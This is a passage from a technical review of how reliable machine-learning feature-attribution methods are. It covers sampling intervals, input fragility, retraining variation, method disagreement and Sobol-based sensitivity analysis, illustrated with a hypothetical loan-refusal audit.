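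The method also predicts how many copies an auditor needs. If each feature is present in a copy with probability ½, the variance of a coefficient after N copies is about $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$, where s² measures the linear model's misfit and $\bar\pi$ is the average closeness weight. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to the desired precision W gives

$$N=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi}\left(\frac{1.96}{W}\right)^2$$

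In this formula, W is the distance from the center of the interval to one end, although the paper calls it the width. An auditor who wants a total width of W needs four times as many copies as the formula gives. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the predicted number of copies ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision.

Slack and colleagues tested their 95% intervals by computing them from 100 copies and checking whether each contained the score from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals contained that score 91–97% of the time. BayesSHAP's contained it only 88% of the time on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, and 90% on German Credit. Slack and colleagues call both methods well calibrated, but on these two datasets BayesSHAP's intervals missed the score at least twice as often as 95% intervals should. The test also measures only repeatability, because the 10,000-copy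 score came from the same method.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) introduce a recent successor, EAGLE, in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*. It chooses the perturbed copies of the input that should reduce uncertainty most while staying near the original. They prove that the number of copies EAGLE needs grows in proportion to the number of features. The proof assumes that the model's output is linear plus noise, which is often untrue of the models that need explaining.

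#### RoSHAP

Xiang and colleagues draw a new training set from the original data with replacement, refit the model, and compute SHAP values for the rows left out. They repeat this many times and add up each feature's absolute SHAP values within each refit. Each feature's ranking score is

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

$P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the feature contributed nothing, $m_j$ is its median total in the other refits, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A feature that always contributes and has a median of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, and 20 if it is 5.

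In a simulation with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information, RoSHAP placed eight of the ten in its top 12 whether it used 1,000 refits or 10. However, the lowest-ranked informative feature fell from 85th with 1,000 refits to 317th with 10. Ten refits give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which the score divides by.

A single SHAP run did worse and gave the most informative feature a score of zero. That zero looks odd because the feature contributed in all 1,000 refits, so a single fit should almost never miss it. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the advantage over ordinary SHAP.

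RoSHAP's variation comes from changing the training data, so it does not measure how much an explanation of a fixed model varies with the random seed. It is more useful to a researcher looking for features that matter across repeated fits than to an auditor explaining one lender's refusal. *Interval-Valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) computes intervals without refitting, and refits only to check whether features with wider intervals vary more.

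#### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues measure the average distance Δ between an explanation and the explanations produced after small changes, then report 1/(1 + Δ). The changes include noise in the input, duplicated features, new training checkpoints and the passage of time. They used 10 seeds and 500 random samples.

The index is not an interval, and its value depends on the distance measure. It can also mix seed noise with the effect being studied. Suppose an auditor runs SmoothGrad twice on the same 784-pixel image, again with 50 copies and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two maps would differ by about 0.1 per pixel, or 2.8 in Euclidean distance, and the index would be 0.26 even though only the seed changed. An auditor should therefore measure the distance between reruns first, then compare any other change with that distance.

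The published results need care too, because one reported average distance is −0.29, which is impossible under the paper's own definition. Sengupta and colleagues also tested an explainer that always returns the same scores. Its reliability over time was a perfect 1, but its scores were worthless for selecting predictive features. Multiplying each gradient by its input value gave a reliability of only 0.21 but selected features that predicted well.

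### Errors that more samples do not reduce

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation error from three other problems: an explanation may fit the model poorly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the method may measure something other than what the claim is about. Intervals for sampling error cover only part of estimation error and none of the other three problems. BayesLIME goes a little further by separately reporting how well its linear model fits. As the number of perturbed copies of the input grows, the intervals around its scores shrink toward zero, but any misfit remains.

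The choice of baseline can affect an attribution more than sampling error does. Changing the baseline moved the refused applicant's postcode score under integrated gradients from 0.8 to 0, and neither score has any sampling error. More samples also would not remove the difference between SHAP and integrated gradients on min(x₁, x₂).

The noise level σ has a similar effect on SmoothGrad. In the rippled lending model, the 95% interval from 50 copies contains the derivative at the applicant's exact postcode value. With 1,000 copies, the interval narrows to ± 0.035 and excludes it, so an auditor who wanted that derivative would become more confident in an incorrect estimate of it.

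## What changes an attribution: the input, the training run and the method

An attribution can also change when the applicant's details differ slightly, the lender retrains the model, or the auditor switches to another method, and extra samples do not remove these changes. Some of them are errors, but others are correct, because a different input or model can have a different explanation.

### Small changes to the input

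In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues made imperceptible changes to images. They call an explanation fragile if such a change can alter it substantially without changing the prediction.

The raw gradient of the rippled lending model is fragile in this sense, because its sign for postcode flips when the applicant's value falls from 2 to 1.95. The integrated gradients attribution, with the average applicant as baseline, only changes from 0.78 to 0.79, because most of the ripple cancels along the path. How much a small input change matters can therefore depend on the attribution method.

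Credit data need a different test, because loan applicants differ in income and debt rather than in invisible pixel noise. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) compare each person's SHAP values with those of plausible counterfactuals, which are similar, artificial people who would get a different decision. They generate these with a program called DiCE, pool the results from several random seeds, remove duplicates, keep the nearest few and measure how far each feature's SHAP value shifts. They test logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision tree on four tabular datasets used in fairness research. They also compare demographic groups, because if explanations were less stable for one group, a lender would be giving that group less reliable reasons.

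A large shift in this test can be correct. Suppose the nearest counterfactual for the refused applicant in the linear model has a postcode value of 0.9 instead of 2. The score falls from 1.3 to 0.86, so the lender would accept, and postcode's SHAP value correctly falls by the same amount, from 0.80 to 0.36. With a fixed background, the shifts in all the SHAP values must add up to the change in the model's output, so any neighbor with a different score must have different SHAP values. Shifts in the SHAP values of features that did not change are more informative. They should be zero in a linear model, and in other models they indicate either an interaction or an error.

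### A very stable method

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, designed a method to resist small input changes. Like integrated gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the input:

1. Divide the path into small steps and record how much the model's output changes at each one.
2. At each step, square the gradient $g_i$ for every feature and convert the squares into weights that add up to 1:

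$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

3. Multiply each feature's weight by the change in output, and add up the results over all the steps.

The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads credit across features. A low τ concentrates credit on the features with the steepest gradients. Myana and colleagues mostly used τ = 3. They prove that the contribution of weight changes to an attribution's change has an upper bound proportional to 1/τ.

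The stability test made 50 small random changes to each of 100 images and recorded the largest effect on the attribution. The table gives results for ResNet101, an image classifier. IDGI is an earlier method that sets the weights in proportion to the squared gradients. The relative change is the percentage change in the attribution divided by the percentage change in the image. The insertion score tracks the network's confidence as pixels are revealed in order of attribution, so higher is better.

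| Method | Largest change | Largest relative change | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.40 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.18 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.49 |
| Entropy-regularized | 0.000086 | 1.1 | 0.49 |

The new method is over 100 times more stable than the next-best method by the first measure. But that measure depends on the size of the scores, so dividing every attribution by 1,000 would make any method look 1,000 times more stable. By the relative measure, the new method is about 12 times more stable than the next-best method, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image. The choice of measure also reverses the comparison between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, because SmoothGrad's attributions change less in absolute terms but more in proportion to their size.

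SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six networks in the main experiment, partly because the test is a poor match for the method. SmoothGrad estimates the effect of small changes to a pixel, while the test hides and reveals whole pixels, which is closer to what integrated gradients measures. Still, averaging away the noise did not make SmoothGrad good at finding the pixels the network needs.

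The entropy-regularized method has a more basic problem for audits, because it can misstate how much each feature added to the score. In the linear lending model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the method's weights are constant. With τ = 3 they are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, which divides the applicant's score of 1.3 into 0.45 for income, 0.43 for debt and 0.42 for postcode. Integrated gradients gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. If the lender adds a fourth feature that the model ignores, such as an application number, that feature has a gradient of zero but still receives 0.30 of the 1.3, because exp(0) = 1. A lower temperature does not solve the problem. At τ = 0.01, income gets practically all the credit, although this applicant's postcode added far more to the score.

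As τ grows, every feature approaches an equal share of the output, whatever the model does. Such an explanation would be extremely stable but would give no information about individual features. Insertion scores show that the method still ranks pixels usefully at τ = 3, but a ranking can be good even when the attributions are nearly equal. Some of the reported stability may therefore come from spreading credit evenly.

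Myana and colleagues also searched for the most damaging small changes instead of choosing them at random. On ResNet101, this raised the change in integrated gradients from 0.69 to 2.04, so results from random changes can understate what a determined attacker could do. Random changes are a reasonable stand-in for rounding and recording errors in an applicant's file, but the worst case matters if the lender or the applicant has a reason to manipulate the explanation.

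### Retraining the model

Retraining can change an explanation a great deal without changing the model's accuracy, especially when two features carry similar information. Suppose the lender's data also include the local unemployment rate, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the postcode's default rate. One training run might produce the original linear model. Another might produce this one:

$$f(x)=-0.6\,x_{\text{income}}+0.5\,x_{\text{debt}}+0.1\,x_{\text{postcode}}+0.3\,x_{\text{unemployment}}$$

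If unemployment in the refused applicant's area is also 2 standard deviations above average, both models give a score of 1.3. Across all applicants, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the models would probably be about equally accurate. But with the average applicant as baseline, postcode's attribution is 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

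Both attributions are correct, because the two models use postcode differently and changing only the postcode would affect their scores differently. An auditor who adds the attributions for the two area features gets 0.8 from both models. Grouping features that carry the same information can therefore make an explanation depend less on the training run, provided the auditor is asking about the area rather than one particular column.

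*Position* (2026), a paper about using machine learning in science, reports a similar effect in networks that differed only in their random seeds. Most of the true gradients in its experiment were around 0.1. The variance of the estimated gradients across seeds exceeded 0.01 in places, so the standard deviation there was at least as large as most of the true gradients. The networks still made similar predictions on data like their training data.

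Training involves several random choices, and Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested three of them separately in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well. The researchers trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in the dropout pattern (the units that training randomly switches off at each step). They then compared pairs of networks with similar accuracy, using inputs for which both predicted the same class, and measured how many of the top-scoring features the two explanations shared.

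Changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most on three tabular datasets, while the three sources of randomness had more similar effects on two image datasets. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights also produced a wider range of accuracies, so fewer networks were close to the best one. The explanations from those few networks still differed more than those from the larger sets produced by the other two sources. An auditor therefore cannot use the number of models that perform well to judge how much explanations vary.

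A lender could fix every random seed and get the same model each time. That would make the explanation reproducible, but the choice of seed would still be arbitrary.

### What smoothing does after retraining

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, asked whether SmoothGrad reduces the differences between training runs. They report that Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) found distinct saliency maps for image networks with different initial weights. Woerl's group proposed averaging the maps of many networks, which requires training them all, whereas SmoothGrad needs only one network.

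Ye and Farnia's theory compares two training sets that differ in a single example. It limits how much this difference can affect how far a saliency map is from the average map over all possible training sets. If B is their upper bound for the plain gradient, their upper bound for SmoothGrad is

$$B\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(1+\beta c)}$$

K depends on the sizes of the network's weights, β on how quickly the slope of the training loss can change, and c on the size of the training steps. B shrinks as the training set grows. More noise lowers SmoothGrad's bound, but usually by less than the factor of 1/σ given in the paper's introduction. If βc is 1, for example, σ must quadruple to halve the bound. SmoothGrad's bound is lower than the plain gradient's only when σ is greater than K.

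A lower upper bound does not prove that the maps are closer. The maps can also get closer just because their values shrink. The theorem assumes that SmoothGrad rescales large inputs, which keeps the network's output within a fixed range. Heavy noise then flattens the smoothed model, and its gradients shrink toward zero. Two maps with values near zero are close together even if they highlight completely different pixels.

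The second result limits the expected distance between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert SG-\nabla f\rVert\le\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt m$$

Here m is the number of input features, and Λ is another constant that depends on the weights. The $\sqrt m$ appears because a noisy copy is typically about $\sigma\sqrt m$ away from the original input, and Λ limits how quickly the gradient can change over that distance. The bound requires an activation function without corners. For max(0, x) at a point just above zero, the gradient is 1 but SmoothGrad is about 0.5, however small σ is. The bound therefore does not cover ReLU networks, including the ResNets in the paper's experiments.

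Ye and Farnia call the distance from the raw gradient "fidelity error" and describe a trade-off between stability and fidelity. Low fidelity error in this sense does not mean that the map correctly identifies what the model relies on. In the rippled lending model, for example, SmoothGrad has more fidelity error than the raw gradient but is a better guide to the effect of moving to another neighborhood.

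Retraining a large network for each single-image change would have taken too much computation, so Ye and Farnia compared networks with bigger differences. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. They also compared published networks that differed in training recipe or architecture. For the smoothed maps, they used 100 noisy copies of each image and a noise level of 15% of the pixel range.

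The table shows two measures of similarity. Overlap is the number of pixels in the top 500 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 500 of at least one. SSIM is the structural similarity index. Each cell gives the value before and after smoothing.

| Difference between the networks | Method | Overlap | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Gradient | 0.061 → 0.122 | 0.163 → 0.227 |
| Training images | Integrated gradients | 0.085 → 0.163 | 0.270 → 0.326 |
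| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.110 → 0.158 | 0.872 → 0.846 |
| Training recipe | Gradient | 0.050 → 0.092 | 0.150 → 0.179 |
| Architecture (ResNet50 and Swin-T) | Gradient | 0.025 → 0.068 | 0.095 → 0.140 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap between the two gradient maps from 0.061 to 0.122, so they shared about 109 of their top 500 pixels instead of about 57. Two random selections of 500 pixels from a 224-by-224 image would share about five, so the maps are clearly related. Even after smoothing, though, almost four in five of one map's top 500 pixels are missing from the other's. Some of the remaining disagreement may be sampling error, since 100 copies are often too few to rank individual pixels.

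For Grad-CAM, whether an auditor would conclude that the explanation was stable depends on the similarity measure they reported. Grad-CAM makes coarse, blocky maps from one of a network's late layers. Its maps from the two networks had an SSIM of 0.872, which suggests near-agreement, but an overlap of only 0.110.

### Averages that describe no model

Researchers sometimes deal with this variation by averaging explanations over many training runs. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) uses a method called EvoXplain to test what such an average represents. The study fitted 10,000 logistic regression models that distinguish tumors from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. It used 100 random splits of the patients into training and test sets, and 100 strengths of regularization, a penalty that discourages large coefficients.

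The most and least regularized models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly regularized models, but in none for the weakly regularized ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 divisions for the strongly regularized models and in 87 for the weakly regularized ones. Sampling error in the explanations cannot have caused this difference, because SHAP values for logistic regression have no random component once the background is fixed.

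An earlier version of the paper reported that the explanations of equally accurate models fell into two distinct groups, each spanning the full range of regularization strengths. That is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because this type of model has a single best fit for any given dataset and regularization strength. The revised paper describes explanations that change gradually with regularization strength and does not claim separate groups.

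Bensmail then simulated analysts who fit models at several regularization strengths, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. On average, the reported list shared 41 genes with the list from the most similar individual model. Which model was most similar depended mainly on the range of strengths the analyst chose to try. For 43 of the 50 simulated analysts, the reported list combined genes from the strongly and weakly regularized models more fully than the list from any single model they fitted. None of the 50 reported lists included HMGCS2.

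A second test repeated a published study's workflow on 20 resampled versions of its patient data. No model's list contained more than 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and none of those 50 genes appeared in all 20 models' lists. The lists still disagreed when the models were evaluated on the same patients, so the disagreement came from the models.

Averaging is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know which genes are often useful for detecting tumors, although the scientist should report how the models were chosen. It explains a loan refusal poorly. In the unemployment example, averaging the two models gives postcode a score of 0.5, but neither model used postcode that way. The averaging that Woerl's group proposed has the same limitation for an auditor, even if its maps are steady.

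*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful attribution depends on which model training happened to produce. It proposes building models whose explanations all use the same fixed set of concepts and the same baseline. This makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but the concepts' weights can still differ between runs.

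### Different methods on the same model

Two attribution methods can disagree about the same model and input. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, after a 2022 paper by Krishna and colleagues. Krishna and colleagues compared the top features, rankings and signs in explanations from popular methods and found that the methods often disagree. They also interviewed data scientists, who tended to resolve disagreements with ad hoc rules. Apicella and colleagues note that Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for LIME and SHAP by measuring how much the two methods' top features overlap.

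For the refused applicant, the gradient and integrated gradients rank the features differently and give income opposite signs. The gradient for income is −0.6 because more income would lower the risk score. The integrated-gradients score for income is +0.3 because this applicant's below-average income raised the risk score. An auditor who misread the gradient's minus sign would report that income had helped the applicant.

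Both signs are correct, and averaging −0.6 and +0.3 would produce a meaningless number. The auditor should instead decide which comparison the claim is about, then choose a method that measures it. Doing this in advance also prevents a lender from trying several methods and reporting the one that ranks postcode last.

Two attributions can differ because they explain different outputs of the model. In Bensmail's study, SHAP explains the model's score before it is converted to a probability, while LIME explains the probability. For logistic regression the two outputs always rise and fall together, but for a neural network they need not. Suppose the lender's network has separate scores for "refuse" and "accept", and the refusal score minus the acceptance score determines the probability of refusal. A one-unit increase in postcode lowers the refusal score by 0.6 and the acceptance score by 1.0.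 The difference rises by 0.4, so refusal becomes more likely, but an attribution for the refusal score alone would show postcode counting in the applicant's favor. Something similar may explain why, when Bensmail trained a neural network repeatedly on the tumor data, a minority of the networks gave explanations that pointed the opposite way from the rest. Explaining the difference between the two scores avoids the problem.

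Agreement between methods is also limited evidence that an attribution is correct. LIME and SHAP both alter features in ways that can create unrealistic applicants, so they might agree because they share an error.

### Which changes undermine which claims

A map that changes because the model changed is correct. A method that gave postcode the same score in the models with and without the unemployment rate would be wrong about at least one of them. Ye and Farnia make a related distinction between someone investigating one model's mistakes, who needs a map that closely follows that model, and someone using models to learn about the world, who needs a map that does not depend much on the training run. An auditor explaining a past refusal needs the first kind of map, so low overlap between the maps of retrained models is not an objection to the explanation.

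The consequences differ for each of the four audit claims.

| Claim | Small input change | Retraining | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| This feature drove this decision | Fatal if the change is within the error in the applicant's data | Not fatal, because the retrained model did not make the decision | Fatal unless the claim specifies the comparison |
| The model ignores this feature | Not fatal, but a real effect at any input refutes the claim | Not fatal for the tested model, but each new version needs its own test | Fatal if the method can give credit to unused features or zero to used ones |
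| One feature matters more than another | Fatal if the order reverses and the claim covers all applicants | Fatal if the claim goes beyond one trained model | Fatal unless the claim defines "matters" |
| The reasons have not changed | Fatal if it moves the scores as much as the update does | Fatal to blaming a difference on the update | Not fatal if the auditor uses one suitable method for both versions |

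For a single decision, an auditor can check whether the attribution holds across all the values that the recorded input could represent. If the lender records postcode default rates to the nearest 0.1 standard deviations, an applicant recorded at 2.0 could have a true value anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05. The gradient of the rippled model changes sign within that range, so an auditor should not report its sign as a reason for the refusal. The integrated gradients attribution passes the test because it stays close to 0.8 across the range.

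The claim that the reasons have not changed needs more care, because ordinary retraining can change them. In the unemployment example, the second model relies much less on postcode, so the claim is false even if the lender changed nothing on purpose. An auditor might still want to know whether an update did more than ordinary retraining would. To test this, the auditor could retrain the old version 19 times with different seeds, add the new version to make 20 models, and calculate how far each model's attributions are, on average, from those of the other 19. If the update had no effect beyond retraining, each model would be equally likely to have the largest average distance, so the new version would have a 5% chance of ranking first. The explainer's settings and seed should stay fixed while the training seed varies, as in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

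## Interactions between inputs, and Sobol indices computed on neural networks

Attribution methods give each feature one score, but a model can also respond to combinations of features. When two features interact, a method can leave out their joint effect, divide it between them, or count it in full for both. The choice can change which feature ranks first.

### Three ways to count an interaction

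Suppose the lender adds a term to the linear lending model, so that debt counts for more in areas with high default rates:

$$f(x) = -0.6\,x_{\text{income}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{debt}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{postcode}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{debt}}\,x_{\text{postcode}}$$

If the features are independent and normally distributed, the new term accounts for about a quarter of the variance in applicants' scores. The table compares four measures of feature importance across all applicants. The Shapley effect applies the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, to the output's variance instead of to one prediction.

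| Feature | Average gradient | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.6 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Debt | 0.5 | 25% | 37% | 49% |
| Postcode | 0.4 | 16% | 28% | 40% |

The interaction the lender added does not change the average signed gradient, because the extra slopes average to zero, as they did for x₂ and x₃ in x₁ + x₂x₃. First-order indices also omit the interaction. Total indices include it for both debt and postcode, so they add up to more than 100%. Shapley effects split it equally between the two features and add up to 100%.

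An auditor checking whether income matters more than postcode would conclude that it does from the first-order indices or the Shapley effects, but not from the total indices.

SHAP also divides the interaction equally when it explains a single decision. The refused applicant, with values of −0.5 for income, 0.4 for debt and 2 for postcode, now scores 1.7. The SHAP values are 0.3 for income, 0.4 for debt and 1.0 for postcode. But a model with no interaction would give this applicant exactly the same SHAP values:

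$$g(x) = -0.6\,x_{\text{income}} + 1.0\,x_{\text{debt}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{postcode}}$$

If the applicant then reduced their debt to −0.2, the first model would give a score of 0.8, below the refusal cutoff of 0.9, and the lender would accept. The second would give 1.1, and the lender would refuse again. The applicant cannot work out from the SHAP values alone whether paying off that much debt would be enough.

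### Where the Shapley effect falls

The statistician Art Owen proved in 2014 that, for independent inputs, the Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total indices. If $V_u$ is the variance of the piece of the Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition that involves exactly the inputs in the set u, and |u| is the number of inputs in that set, then

$$Sh_i=\frac{1}{V(Y)}\sum_{u\ni i}\frac{V_u}{|u|},\qquad S_i\le Sh_i\le T_i$$

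The formula follows from two properties of the Shapley value. It is additive, so each piece of the variance can be divided separately and the results summed. It is also symmetric, and an interaction contributes nothing until all its inputs are known, so those inputs must get equal shares. For each of its inputs, a three-way interaction therefore adds nothing to the first-order index, a third of its variance to the Shapley effect and all of its variance to the total index. Since variances cannot be negative, an input's Shapley effect is at least as large as its first-order index and at most as large as its total index.

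An example in Owen's (2016) lecture slides, *Sobol' Indices*, shows why that last condition matters. Three workers each earn 4 million francs alone. The pairs earn 9, 10 and 11 million, and all three together earn 15 million. Worker A's Shapley value is 4.5 million, although A earns 4 million alone and also adds 4 million when joining the other two. The Shapley value falls outside the range because the three-way interaction is negative, with the full team earning 3 million less than the sum of the individual and pair effects.

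The first-order and total indices need far fewer model runs than the Shapley effect, so an auditor can use them to bound it. The gap between them measures how much a feature interacts with others, which cannot be determined from the Shapley effect alone. For this reason, Rabitti and Borgonovo propose a separate interaction index in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*. Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt (2025), in *Plots for XAI*, draw features and their pairwise interactions as graphs, using either Sobol or Shapley indices.

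For the whole model, the sum of all the total indices minus 1 is an upper limit on the share of variance that comes from interactions. For the lender's model this limit is 24.5%, which is also the exact share because the only interaction involves two features. Owen estimated the sum at 1.005 for a test function with 500 inputs, so interactions contribute at most about 0.5% of its variance.

An auditor cannot get Shapley effects by squaring SHAP values and averaging them over applicants. SHAP assigns half of the interaction to postcode, and squaring that half leaves only a quarter of the interaction's variance. Postcode's share would be 25% instead of 28%.

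### Sobol indices for one image

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, calculated Sobol indices for image classifiers. An image has too many pixels for the usual design, so they divided it into an 11-by-11 grid and treated each of the 121 regions as one input:

1. Generate masks, each with 121 numbers between 0 and 1, from a Sobol' sequence.
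2. Apply each mask to the image. A value of 1 leaves a region unchanged, 0 replaces it with a fixed color such as black, and values in between fade it.
3. Arrange the masks in two matrices of 32 rows, and swap one column at a time between them, as in the standard Sobol design. This takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the network.
4. Calculate the indices with Jansen's formulas and enlarge the 11-by-11 result to the size of the image.

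The total and first-order indices give separate maps. A region with a high total index and a low first-order index matters mainly in combination with other regions. In one example, the tips of a lynx's ears mattered only when an eye was also visible. The indices have no sign, so a region that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

Fel and colleagues tested the maps with a deletion score. They replaced pixels with gray, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the network's score for the class. A lower deletion score means the class score fell faster. The table gives averages over 2,000 photographs for four image networks in common use in 2021. RISE is an earlier method that uses masks with regions switched fully on or off.

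| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The total-index map did best on ResNet50V2, but both integrated gradients and SmoothGrad beat it on the other three networks. Its main advantage is needing only the network's outputs. It also beat RISE on all four networks with about half as many runs. It did less well on the insertion test, which reveals pixels instead of hiding them. On ResNet50V2 it scored 0.370, compared with 0.445 for SmoothGrad and 0.546 for RISE, where higher is better. Fel and colleagues consider insertion less relevant because it mostly tests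 images that are nearly all gray.

They take the gap between the total and first-order maps as evidence that interactions matter. But sampling error could explain much of the gap, because 32 rows are very few for estimating first-order indices. Suppose two regions each have a total index of 2% and the network's outputs are roughly normal. With 32 random rows, the standard error of the difference between their estimated total indices would be about 0.7 percentage points. For their first-order indices it would be about 7 points, far more than most real differences among 121 regions. On EfficientNet and MobileNetV2, the first-order maps did worse than deleting pixels in random order, as one might expect if the maps were mostly noise.

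Fel and colleagues also measured how quickly the maps converge. They compared each map with one from 10,000 runs, using 500 images, EfficientNet and a coarser 7-by-7 grid. After 7,000 runs, the rank correlation was 0.97 for the Sobol method and 0.73 for RISE. This test may overstate the Sobol method's stability. A Sobol' sequence produces the same points every time unless the software scrambles it, so the 7,000-run map may have reused many of the masks behind the 10,000-run map. The result also does not apply directly to the 11-by-11 maps, which have more regions and fewer rows.

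On text, the Sobol method performed worse than occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change in the output. Fel and colleagues explained 1,000 film-review sentences, then deleted the highest-ranked words. For BERT, a language model trained to classify the reviews, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.531 with occlusion and 0.662 with total indices. Adding signs to the indices improved the score to 0.598. The masks had removed half the words on average, often including those that determined the classification. When the masks removed only 5% of the words, the signed version scored 0.527, about the same as occlusion.

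### Variance over masks is not variance over data

The indices in this method describe how the output varies as regions of one image fade in and out, rather than across real images. The masks also leave regions half faded on average, so almost none of the samples look like the original photograph.

The same method can give very different shares from the population indices, as the linear lending model shows. If each mask moves the refused applicant's features part of the way toward the average applicant, postcode accounts for 83% of the variance, income for 12% and debt for 5%. Across real applicants, the shares were 21%, 47% and 32%. The integrated-gradients scores with the same baseline are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and for a linear model the mask-based shares are proportional to the squares of these scores. The mask-based Sobol indices are therefore closer to a local attribution than to the population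 Sobol indices, and they need a stated baseline for the same reason a local attribution does.

### SensX: random walks from one input

Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026), in *SensX*, adapted the Morris method, which changes one input at a time. Instead of using many random starting points, SensX starts every walk at the input that needs explaining. The 2025 preprint, *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning*, describes the steps:

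1. Choose how far the features may move, by widening the range of random changes until the model's typical output stops changing.
2. Pick a random end point within that range, and change the features to their end values one at a time in random order.
3. At each step, divide the absolute change in the output by the change in the feature. Average the results for each feature over many walks.

The walks can detect interactions that the gradient misses. If the output is the product of debt and postcode, the gradient at the average applicant is zero for both. On a walk from that applicant that changes one feature and then the other, only the second change affects the output. Since the order is random, both features get credit. But the score is a slope, so it depends on the features' units, and an auditor would need to standardize a credit model's inputs first.

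On a synthetic benchmark where the relevant features differ between inputs, SensX's top two features were both relevant for 95% of inputs, compared with 58% for the best version of Kernel SHAP or integrated gradients. The preprint used a similar test with ten features, in which the value of the tenth determined whether features 1–4 or 5–8 decided the label. Five features were relevant to each input, so two features chosen at random would both have been relevant 22% of the time.

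Aggarwal and colleagues also explained a vision transformer, an image network that processes its input in square patches. They scored every pixel in each color channel, for a total of 150,528 features. In the preprint, the map for a network that detects smiles had high scores around the mouth, but it also showed a faint grid where pixels at the edges and centers of the 16-by-16 patches scored higher than their neighbors. This suggests that the network is more sensitive to some positions within a patch than to others. Fel and colleagues used an 11-by-11 grid, whose regions are about 20 pixels wide and too coarse to show this pattern.

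At that resolution, each walk needs a model run for every feature. A walk took up to seven minutes on one graphics processor, so 100 walks could take almost 12 hours. Kernel SHAP could not be used because it would have needed at least 33 terabytes of memory for a single image.

The last case was a system that combines several models to analyze gene activity across slices of tissue. SensX found that the system relied on artifacts of the grid used in preprocessing and favored areas with little stain. An auditor would want to know about both, and could check the first by shifting the grid and rerunning the system.

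### Correlated inputs

SensX, the masks of Fel and colleagues, SmoothGrad's noise and the standard Sobol design all change each feature independently. Real features are often correlated, so changing them independently causes two problems.

The first is that the variance no longer has a unique decomposition. In the earlier retraining example, the local unemployment rate, U, had a correlation of 0.95 with the postcode default rate, P. The original linear model ignores U and adds 0.4P to the score. But one can also write

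$$0.4P = 0.38U + 0.4(P-0.95U)$$

where the two terms on the right are uncorrelated. The left side gives all the variance to postcode, while the right side gives about 90% of it to unemployment. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, review many attempts to extend the decomposition to correlated inputs, and note that none has produced a single agreed definition.

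Owen's bounds also fail. P's first-order index is 20.8%, the share of the variance in the lender's scores that knowing P would remove. Its total index is only 2.0%, because U and the other features already provide most of the information P gives about the scores. An auditor would be wrong to take that 2.0% as evidence that the model barely uses postcode.

The second problem is that independent changes create inputs that rarely occur in practice. In real areas, P and U would differ by more than 0.95 standard deviations less than 0.3% of the time. If an auditor swaps postcodes at random and leaves unemployment unchanged, about half of the altered applicants have a gap that large. A model's behavior on such applicants may have little to do with how it treats real ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models give systematically unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that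 explanation methods use, and proved that this makes the explanations worse. They propose recalibrating the model's probabilities for these inputs without changing its original predictions.

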